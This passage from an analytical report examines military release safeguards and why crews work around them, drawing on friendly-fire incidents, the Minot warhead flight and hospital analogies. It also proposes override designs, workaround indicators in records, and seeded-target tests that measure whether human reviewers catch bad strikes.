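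Wrong strikes also do military harm. The two Patriot errors killed three trained aircrew and destroyed two aircraft. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet after sailors mistook it for an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the officer on watch went almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement without ordering a cease-fire. A wrong strike may also leave the real enemy unharmed, as the attack on the Kunduz hospital did. Counting escaped targets but not these losses makes speed look more valuable than it is.

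### Exemptions and authority given in advance

Forces can save time by making some decisions before a threat appears. On the US Navy's Aegis system, commanders choose different levels of automation for different threats and areas. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) presents this as human judgement that doesn't need someone to approve every shot. Davidovic also argues that if a system works better without a person in the loop, keeping one is very hard to justify on safety grounds.

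That argument is convincing for defences that must react very fast, if someone has tested the system in the conditions where it will operate. The Patriot settings might have suited a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft. People needed to reconsider them in Iraq because the mix of aircraft and missiles was so different.

An exemption for incoming weapons, which would probably have covered the Tornado, moves the decision to whoever defines an incoming weapon. They should therefore base the definition on the weapons the enemy actually has and test it against the flight paths of friendly and civilian aircraft. Planners can also set aside safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended.

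Delegated authority may save minutes because a local commander who already has permission to attack vehicles in one area doesn't have to call headquarters. The commander or crew can still examine each vehicle and give consent. In Ukraine, higher commanders set the boundaries and restrictions beforehand and can follow events on the shared map. A specification should treat permission from headquarters and the local review as separate steps, so that removing one does not remove the other.

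For air defence, a deadline may work better than a fixed delay. The console can calculate the last moment the crew can fire and still intercept the threat, leaving time for a second shot, and show them how long they have left. They can use that time to look for a change of course, check the altitude and ask another unit what it sees. If the deadline passes without a decision, the weapon should normally stay locked. A commander who expects a heavy missile attack may choose automatic fire instead, but that setting should expire when the attack ends, before friendly aircraft start returning.

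## Finding and reducing workarounds

A workaround lets a crew satisfy or avoid a release safeguard without doing the check it is meant to ensure, so the safeguard no longer protects anyone. It differs from inattentive clicking, in which the operator follows the procedure but no longer looks at what they are confirming. People who use a workaround usually know at first that they are skipping something, but newcomers may learn it as the procedure.

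### Why competent people skip steps

Skilled, conscientious people use workarounds too, often because a step blocks urgent work. A crew that has to wait 20 minutes for an approval while troops are under fire will look for a faster way.

A step may also seem pointless because it rarely catches anything. Suppose a check takes 45 minutes, a crew does it 100 times a year, and one check in 2,000 finds a fault. Over a three-year posting, a crew member does 300 checks and has an 86 percent chance of never finding a fault. Skipping them all would have saved 225 hours, usually with no visible harm. The check may still be worthwhile if a missed fault would be disastrous, but the crew member can't learn that from experience.

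Once most colleagues skip a step, anyone who does it properly holds up the others. If nobody reviews how crews work, the shortcut can continue for years.

### Strikes labelled as self-defence

The United States dropped about 112,000 bombs and missiles on Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2019. In the Fresh Air radio interview *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, New York Times reporter Dave Philipps described a secret strike cell called Talon Anvil. It had about 20 members, mostly from the Army's Delta Force, and launched perhaps 80 to 90 percent of the strikes.

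Under the normal procedure, staff had to watch a target for a certain time, looking for civilians and evidence of enemy activity. A commander then decided whether to attack, sometimes with a lawyer at hand. This could take minutes or weeks. Strikes in self-defence were exempt.

According to Philipps, the commander said "no" or "wait" too often for the cell's liking. The cell began labelling most of its strikes as self-defence, including some far behind the front line. Pilots sometimes refused to release weapons, and intelligence analysts in the United States called to object, but the cell remained in charge.

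Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, found that the proportion of civilian casualties rose every year the cell operated in Syria. It reached about ten times the rate for similar operations in Afghanistan. The self-defence label may not explain all of that, since the places and the fighting also differed. Philipps's sources noticed that bad strikes sometimes came in clusters when a new team arrived, which suggests that inexperience contributed.

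Some people defended the cell's aggression to Philipps by arguing that a more cautious campaign might have taken eight years instead of four, and that the longer ISIS occupation might have harmed more people. This is a serious argument for approving strikes faster, but it does little to justify calling them self-defence, because commanders who accepted the trade-off could have changed the rule openly.

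The official response dealt mainly with one strike, near Baghuz in Syria on 18 March 2019. U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) found that the ground commander acted within the rules for defensive strikes. The commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area, but some of the data was inaccurate. The review also found "numerous policy compliance deficiencies" that delayed reporting of the casualties, but no evidence that anyone meant to conceal them.

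The death toll is also in dispute. The Pentagon counted 52 enemies and four civilians killed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. Philipps put the total at about 80 and said the military had not classified about 60 of them as either fighters or civilians.

Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that several current and former senior special operations officers denied that carelessness was widespread. The Army's review can't settle that question because it covered only one day's strikes. The military could investigate the wider allegation by comparing the time and place of every self-defence strike with the recorded positions of friendly troops.

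### Missed checks at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. It was supposed to carry only missiles without warheads. Staff had changed the plan for which missiles to send, but the change never reached the documents that crews used each day. As a result, one group of missiles still had its warheads, which nobody could see from the outside.

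Four groups at Minot should have checked the missiles in turn. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) found that the first group did not check properly and that the other three did not follow the procedure either. A crew at Barksdale followed it after the flight and found the warheads, so the check could catch the error when carried out properly.

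The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work until it was complete. To save time, crews routinely started the next job before it was finished. They may also have assumed that the missiles had no warheads, which would explain why they skipped a check for them.

The wording of the procedure made this easier. Checklists required crews to "verify" what each missile carried, but some of the other crews the Board's investigators spoke to didn't think this meant physically looking. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each group to sign for bomber weapons by serial number when taking them over, although it kept that rule for land-based missile warheads.

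Inspectors had not noticed the drift. The main readiness inspection tested only part of the job, sometimes with a single aircraft. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Board's inquiry, told senators that inspections had become too limited to demonstrate readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* describes firings, new training and better handling of the weapons after the incident. The Board recommended restoring signed handovers, storing nuclear weapons separately and making inspections more comprehensive. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that about three and a half years after the flight, the Board also recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units. The two recommendations are compatible because one thorough inspection can reveal more than several that test very little.

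### The Black Hawk shootdown and practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had each made one fast pass and mistaken the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

A written order required pilots who intercepted an unidentified aircraft to contact a commander aboard a radar plane, who had the authority to stop an attack. In its review *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the congressional watchdog GAO quotes officials who said the order was designed to slow engagements so that headquarters could check what was happening. The helicopters posed no threat to the fighters, so a delay would have done very little harm.

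The pilots spoke to a controller on the radar plane but did not contact the commander. The commander knew about the intercept but didn't step in. The commander later explained that the pilots had not seemed committed to an attack and had acted faster than expected. A representative of the accident board told GAO that contacting the commander "may not have been common practice".

The controllers had also departed from the usual procedure. One controller handled aircraft on the way to the zone and was supposed to hand them over to another when they entered it. Leveson, Allen and Storey explain in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that helicopters usually stayed close to its edge, so controllers probably saw handing them over twice as wasted effort. Skipping the handover seemed safe until the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The second controller wasn't tracking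 them, and nobody warned the fighter pilots.

Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, calls this practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each shortcut makes sense to the people who take it, and every uneventful day makes it seem safer. The danger grows when others still rely on the written rule. For example, the commander on the radar plane expected the pilots to ask for guidance before attacking.

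Snook attributes the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that kept the two controllers from sitting together. Leveson and colleagues dispute this part of his explanation because controllers normally kept the helicopters with the first controller even when they sat side by side, so a working terminal might not have helped.

Leveson and colleagues consider it more important that nobody was monitoring how practice had changed. The overall commander had flown in the helicopters and believed the radar crews were tracking them well. Experienced staff were on the radar plane that day to guide a new crew, but one was taking a break and another was resting.

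Snook concluded that everyone behaved much as one would expect, but officials told GAO that some F-15 pilots had a discipline problem. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored the airborne commander's order to break off an intercept. The director of operations then told the F-15 representative at a meeting that the airborne commander's word was final. GAO could not establish whether the squadron commander, who flew the second fighter in the shootdown, attended.

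If the cause was drift, the force needed a procedure that suited the work, and if it was defiance, the force needed firmer enforcement. The evidence suggests that both contributed. It also shows that a verbal reminder can achieve little, since the pilots failed to make the required contact a week after one was given. Within a day of the shootdown, commanders had added helicopter flight times to the daily flight schedule, which removed one cause of the error without relying on the pilots to remember an instruction.

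### Two hospital safeguards with different outcomes

Hospitals have had to deal with workarounds to two safeguards against treating the wrong patient. The first was a limit of one open patient record at a time. The revised US guidance dropped this limit after a randomised trial and other studies found no benefit. It had seemed reasonable because doctors had reported sometimes placing an order in the wrong record after switching records to deal with an interruption.

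Weatherford and colleagues explain that the limit also seemed to create new risks. Doctors who needed more than one record reported using a colleague's log-in or giving orders aloud. A shared log-in puts the wrong name in the record, and a spoken order may bypass the software's other checks.

The second safeguard is a barcode on the patient's wristband, which staff scan before giving care. Some staff scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside. The system records a match, although nobody has confirmed who is in the bed.

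The revised guidance recommends barcodes or another electronic check more strongly than before, because they prevent errors even though some people work around them. In one analysis, hospitals that identified patients electronically had less than a third as many blood samples labelled for the wrong patient as hospitals using manual methods. Under the guidance, hospitals should test how the scanners fit into the work and monitor their use.

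It also recommends biometric checks, such as scanning the veins in a patient's palm, which require the patient to be present. But these checks can face privacy restrictions, and facial recognition may be less accurate for Black patients.

A targeting system has the same weakness as the wristband if it treats opening the right file as proof that the operator looked at the right target. Asking the operator to mark the vehicle on the live image is closer to scanning the patient's palm.

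### Designing an emergency override

Some emergencies leave no time for a release step, so a system needs an official way to override it. An override becomes a loophole when people can use it without anyone finding out whether there was an emergency. To prevent this, each use should have a stated reason, a named person who made the decision and an automatic review.

The reason has to be specific enough for a reviewer to check. A reviewer can compare "second patrol under fire from the ridge" with radio logs and troop positions, but "self-defence" is only a category. The operator can say the reason aloud while acting or add it immediately afterwards, so that recording it doesn't delay the response.

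The record should name the individual who decided, not just the unit. That person needs the authority to decide and must use their own credentials.

The system should open the review automatically, preserve the video and messages, and send the case to someone outside the unit. According to Philipps, the units that ordered strikes in Syria often assessed the civilian casualties themselves. Just Security, citing the New York Times, reports that an evaluator for the Pentagon's inspector general could not find footage from the drone used to call in the Baghuz strike.

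An override should skip only the steps that the emergency leaves no time for. Troops under fire may be unable to wait for headquarters, but the crew can often still check where friendly forces are. The override should cover only the stated threat and expire soon afterwards.

Suppose a force makes 100 strikes a week, five of them under an override, and reviewing each override takes two hours, or ten hours a week in total. If 80 strikes use the override, the reviews take 160 hours, which is a full working week for four people. Commanders who want to shorten the reviews should first find out why the normal procedure no longer suits most strikes.

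Fear of a review could also make someone hesitate in a real emergency. Reviewers should accept an honest, reasonable decision even if the threat turns out to be false. They should also examine cases where a crew waited for approval when it should have used the override.

### Signs in the records

Records can reveal a workaround before it causes an accident, although each sign may have an innocent explanation.

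| Sign | Possible workaround | Innocent explanation | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most strikes use an exception | Staff label ordinary strikes as emergencies | Friendly troops are under heavy attack | Troop positions and reports of enemy fire |
| Approvals come faster than anyone could do the check | Staff approve without checking | They did the check earlier in another system | The times when they opened the evidence |
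| One person's credentials appear constantly | Colleagues share a log-in | A staff shortage forces one person to work long hours | The duty roster |
| The next job starts before a check ends | Crews overlap the steps to save time | Someone entered the times later from memory | What an observer sees on an ordinary day |
| Every override has the same reason | Staff enter whatever the system accepts | The menu offers too few choices | Radio logs from the time of each strike |

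A reviewer should look at changes as well as totals. If the share of strikes labelled self-defence rises from 10 to 70 percent while reports of troops under fire stay level, the unit is probably using the label differently. If both rise, the fighting may explain the change. An account that approves targets for 22 hours in one day almost certainly has more than one user.

If crews never had to log a step, the records won't show that they have stopped doing it, so someone also has to watch ordinary work and ask crews which steps they skip when they are busy. Crews will answer more honestly if the force promises not to punish them for describing a common shortcut.

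Complaints can give earlier warning. Six months before the Black Hawk shootdown, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often and said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighter pilots. Leveson and colleagues report that the helicopters got new radios only after the accident.

### Enforcing, redesigning or removing the step

Once a force finds a workaround, it has to enforce the bypassed step, redesign it or remove it. Leaving the workaround in place is usually the worst option, because other people will keep relying on a check that isn't happening.

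Enforcing a step makes sense when it catches errors and crews have time to do it. In the Minot case, the crew at Barksdale found the warheads by following the procedure. Enforcing that check also meant stating what people had to look at, because ordering them to "verify" more carefully would not have cleared up the confusion.

If a useful step doesn't fit the work, the force should redesign it. Suppose a long check catches 50 percent of bad targets, but crews skip it for 60 percent of targets. It would catch 20 percent of the bad ones. A shorter check that catches 40 percent, and that crews skip 5 percent of the time, would catch 38 percent. This assumes crews are equally likely to skip the check for good and bad targets. If they skip it mainly when they are rushed, and rushed targets are more often wrong, the longer check is even less effective.

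Redesign can also mean speeding up the approval that people are avoiding. If a strike cell labels attacks as self-defence because the commander takes an hour to answer, putting a second qualified commander on duty may remove much of the incentive. If the cell does it because the commander keeps refusing weak targets, the force should enforce the refusals instead.

A force should remove a step that doesn't prevent errors even when people follow it, as the hospital guidance did with the limit on open records. But a step that has caught nothing so far may still be useful. After 300 checks without a fault, the true fault rate could plausibly be as high as one in 100. The force should test the step on known bad cases before dropping it, unless the step is causing harm.

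Removing a step should be an official decision, communicated to everyone who relies on it. If pilots no longer have to call the commander before attacking, the commander needs to know so they don't wait for the call.

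## Testing whether a safeguard catches bad strikes

A high approval rate can come from careful or careless review. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 nominated targets and approve 99 percent of them. One reviews a good list carefully and finds every bad target on it, while the other gets a much worse list and refuses one target in 100 at random.

| | Careful unit | Careless unit |
|---|---:|---:|
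| Targets approved | 990 | 990 |
| Bad targets on the list | 10 | 100 |
| Bad targets refused | 10 | 1 |
| Good targets refused | 0 | 9 |
| Bad targets approved | 0 | 99 |

Testers can tell the units apart by placing known bad targets, called seeded test targets, among real or simulated ones and checking whether reviewers refuse them.

The test should report the share of bad targets that reviewers refuse, the share of good targets they wrongly refuse, and the time they take. If it covered only bad targets, reviewers who refused everything would get a perfect score.

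Psychologists combine the two shares into a measure called d-prime, which shows how well people tell two kinds of thing apart:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The measure *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) shows how well crews tell bad targets from good ones. *H* is the share of bad targets refused, *F* is the share of good targets refused, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that without a release step, crews refuse 60 percent of bad targets and 5 percent of good ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.9. If the step raises those shares to 80 and 15 percent, *d′* is still 1.9, so crews are more suspicious but no better at judging targets. If they refuse 80 percent of bad targets and still only 5 percent of good ones, *d′* rises to 2.5.

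Extra suspicion may be worthwhile when a wrong strike is much worse than a lost target. But a force might get the same effect more easily by telling crews to refuse strikes when in doubt.

### Threat images at airports

Many airports already test their staff this way during ordinary work. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the screen shows at once whether it was a test. If it was, the screener checks the bag's image again without the added item.

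*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. The software added a threat image to 2.9 percent of bags. The study compared the screeners' scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past them. Screeners who did better on the projected threats were also more likely to find the real items.

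Screeners found 79 percent of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones. A unit that refuses 90 percent of seeded targets may similarly refuse a smaller share of genuine bad targets.

Some test images used in airport baggage screening look fake, which can make the test easier. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images. In about one image in six, the added item lay at an unnatural angle to the things around it. They estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 percent, so the flaw made the test only slightly easier. A seeded target could have a similar flaw, such as an unusual reference number on its file.

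Scores at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied also rose over the four years. The researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the stored items. Targeting staff talk to each other, so testers should retire a seeded target once a unit has seen it.

The airport data can't show how often screeners wrongly stopped a harmless bag, because the system kept only totals for the ordinary bags they rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Testers of a targeting system can avoid this problem by including targets they know to be valid.

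### How rarity affects detection

Airports add fake threats to baggage screening partly because real ones hardly ever appear, and people miss rare targets more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 percent raised the miss rate fourfold.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people became much more likely to say there was no target, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

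Bad nominations are rare in targeting and the usual answer is "approve", so these results suggest that reviewers will approve too many targets. But searching a crowded image differs from judging one nominated target. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified single items without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people broadened it to include more items. A reviewer who seldom sees a bad target and never hears how strikes turned out might therefore start refusing too many targets. Airport research can't show whether a targeting team will approve too many or refuse too many, so testers have to measure this with a realistic rate of bad targets.

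Some familiar safeguards may do little to help people catch bad strikes when those are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes experiments in which neither slowing people's answers nor having two people search together improved detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also raised false alarms.

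Seeding a task with known targets can also improve detection, so it can change the performance it is supposed to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students searched for rare letters. In one experiment, mixing in extra targets with feedback raised detection from 68 to 76 percent. In another, students searched for two letters. When the extra trials showed only one of them, students got better at finding that letter but not the other.

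If every seeded target is a tanker labelled as a launcher, reviewers may get better at spotting tankers without getting better at noticing an outdated file. Testers should use several kinds of error and hold some back for later rounds. They should also wait until a round ends to give feedback, unless crews will get the same feedback in service.

### Running the test

Testers should begin with errors like those behind the force's own bad strikes and near misses, such as a mistyped coordinate, a misidentified truck or a barracks that has become a clinic. In some tests, every display should repeat the same error because the file, the map and the software's label all draw on one outdated record.

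For each seeded target, testers should note where the reviewer could have found evidence of the error. If a recent image showing it was one click away, a miss suggests that the reviewer didn't look at the image or didn't understand it. If the system held no such evidence, more careful review would not have helped, and the force needs better data. Testers should report the two kinds of miss separately, because a combined score would hide which problem needs fixing.

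About two or three bad targets in every 100 would be close to the rate at the European airport. If half the targets were bad, reviewers would expect bad targets and might check much more carefully than they do at work. If the force has an estimate of its real error rate, testers should use that instead, although a very low rate would require a longer test.

The same crews should work both with and without the release step, because a comparison between different crews might only show which crew was better. Half the crews should start with the step and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either arrangement. The two sets of targets should be different but equally hard.

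Testers should repeat the comparison after crews have used the system for several weeks. In the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, a test on the first day alone would have made the unchanging warning look far more effective than it was.

Testers should run some sessions late in a long shift, with a full queue and radio calls interrupting the work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites airport data in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The drop was only 2 percent at first, but performance declined faster as the shift went on. Testers should report busy and quiet sessions separately, because a good average could hide a step that fails when crews are overloaded.

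### Keeping test targets away from live weapons

If a reviewer approves a seeded target during a real operation, the force has an approved attack on a place it should not hit. Airport screening tests don't carry this risk, because a screener who misses a projected image of a bomb has not let a real one through. Software could delete the seeded target before weapon release, but it could fail, or an officer might radio the coordinates to a crew first.

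Live seeding could also affect decisions about real targets. A reviewer who mistakes a real clinic for a test target might carelessly approve a strike on it, expecting the software to block the attack. Every test target would also take up time that reviewers need for real ones.

Simulation avoids these dangers by using invented targets on a console with no connection to weapons. It can include any error, but the invented files may look artificial. Replay uses the same kind of console to show past nominations with the information staff had at the time. These files have the realistic clutter of actual operations, but the force knows the right answers only for targets it later investigated, and reviewers may recognise a notorious case. A sensible test would use both simulation and replay.

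Crews usually know that nobody can die in a test, so they may be more careless or more relaxed than in combat. An unannounced exercise would be more realistic but also riskier. Hawaii's false missile alert, for example, began as an unannounced drill. Testers should physically disconnect the weapons and the links to other units before running an unannounced exercise.

### How many seeded targets a test needs

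A short test can't rule out a low miss rate, even if reviewers catch every seeded target. If reviewers miss a share *m* of bad targets, and each result is independent, the chance that they catch all *n* seeded targets is (1 − *m*)^*n*. With a true miss rate of 5 percent, they would still catch all 60 targets about 5 percent of the time, since 0.95^60 is about 0.046. Statisticians conventionally use a 5 percent chance as the cutoff, so a perfect score on 60 targets rules out only miss rates above about 5 percent. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of seeded targets.

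| Seeded targets, with none missed | Miss rate that the test still allows | Total targets if 3% are seeded |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 60 | about 5% | 2,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |

Reviewing 10,000 targets at one minute each takes 167 hours, or just over eight hours for each of 20 reviewers. At ten minutes per target, each reviewer needs about 83 hours, or two working weeks, which a large force could spread over several months of training.

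Most tests will find some misses. If reviewers miss 6 of 60 seeded targets, the best estimate of the miss rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 21 percent.

Comparing performance with and without the step also takes many targets. If the step raises the share of bad targets refused from 60 to 80 percent, testers need about 80 seeded targets in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If it raises the share only to 70 percent, they need about 360.

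These figures all assume independent decisions. If ten reviewers each judge the same 30 targets, they produce 300 decisions, but these are not all independent, because one unusually easy target affects ten of them.

Judging individual reviewers takes even more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough comparison. They recommend getting more reliable scores before sending someone for retraining, which took an average of 214 tests. A force should therefore be slow to punish a reviewer for missing two seeded targets out of ten.

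### Published tests on weapon interfaces

An early experiment with a planted error came from work on a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain had 64 students choose which missile to divert to a new target. The students worked from a printed table and circled their answers. Each made one decision with the table alone and another with symbols that ranked the computer's suggestions.

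For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer had not taken into account, which made its top suggestion wrong. Students decided faster with the suggestions, but they gave significantly more wrong answers when the top suggestion was wrong than when it was right.

The designers responded to the test by limiting what the software did, before anyone had built the full version. The next prototype would list the missiles that could reach the target but would not recommend one.

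The experiment can't show how often trained operators would make such errors, because the participants were students who each made one decision with the aid. They also chose a missile rather than deciding whether to attack. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues used another missile-planning task in *Effects of Time Pressure* to study whether people rely more on automation when they are short of time. Their study is a useful precedent for adding time pressure to a test.

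No public trial appears to have measured how many bad targets military crews refuse with and without a release step. Militaries may have unpublished results, but a buyer should see them before accepting a supplier's claim that a confirmation screen works.

### What to monitor after fielding

Once a system is in service, its records can show when reviewers' behaviour changes. The force should keep the full distribution of review times, because an average can hide very short reviews. If a reviewer spends two seconds on half the targets and 58 seconds on the other half, the average is 30 seconds. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and answer sooner that nothing is there. Reviews that get steadily shorter are therefore worth investigating.

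Counting each reviewer's refusals helps test the safeguard when reviewers receive similar targets. Suppose 2 percent of targets are bad and a competent reviewer catches 80 percent of them. That reviewer should correctly refuse about eight of every 500 targets. If a reviewer refuses none of 500, chance is very unlikely to be the reason. A reviewer who refuses 100 may be overcautious, or may be the only one opening the newest images.

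The force should also count reversals, in which someone approves a target and withdraws the approval soon afterwards. Hospitals use a similar pattern to find wrong-patient orders. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) recommends interviewing staff soon after the event to check whether it was an error. A reversal may not be an error if, for example, the target was a truck that drove away.

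Records of why crews aborted releases show which errors the reviewers missed but the crew caught. If crews keep aborting because a building looks occupied, the earlier review may be relying on old images. A fall in aborts could mean that the target lists have improved or that crews have stopped checking for errors.

All these records leave out bad strikes that nobody noticed, so the force needs to repeat the seeded test periodically, and after any software update that changes the target list or the screen.

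### What US test policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of military systems that use AI. It covers some parts of a good test but leaves out the most direct measures of human review.

| Practice | What the manual says |
|---|---|
| Test data that may contain errors and that developers have not seen | Required |
| Simulation of infrequent and dangerous conditions | Required in the test strategy |
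| Evaluation of whether users recognise and react to unexpected system behaviour | Required |
| Monitoring after fielding | Requires a plan to identify changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing |
| Seeded bad targets for human reviewers | Not mentioned |
| Review times, refusals by reviewer and reversals | Not mentioned |
| Aborted releases and their reasons | Not mentioned by name, though testers must document unexpected outcomes |

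The manual requires testers to evaluate "response time" and "workload", but it defines these as how quickly the system responds and how much work it can handle. Neither measures how long a person spends on a target. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so its rules could fail to cover a tool that uses a language model to summarise target files.

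*DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), an advisory Department of Defense guidebook for testing during development, says it is critical to test human-machine teaming and calibrated trust. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its performance warrants.

A program could follow the manual without anyone counting how many bad targets its reviewers reject. A buyer can get that count by writing a seeded test into the contract, with known bad targets mixed in among those the reviewers check. The contract should set the types of error, the number of targets and the pass mark before testing begins, and someone other than the supplier should choose the targets.
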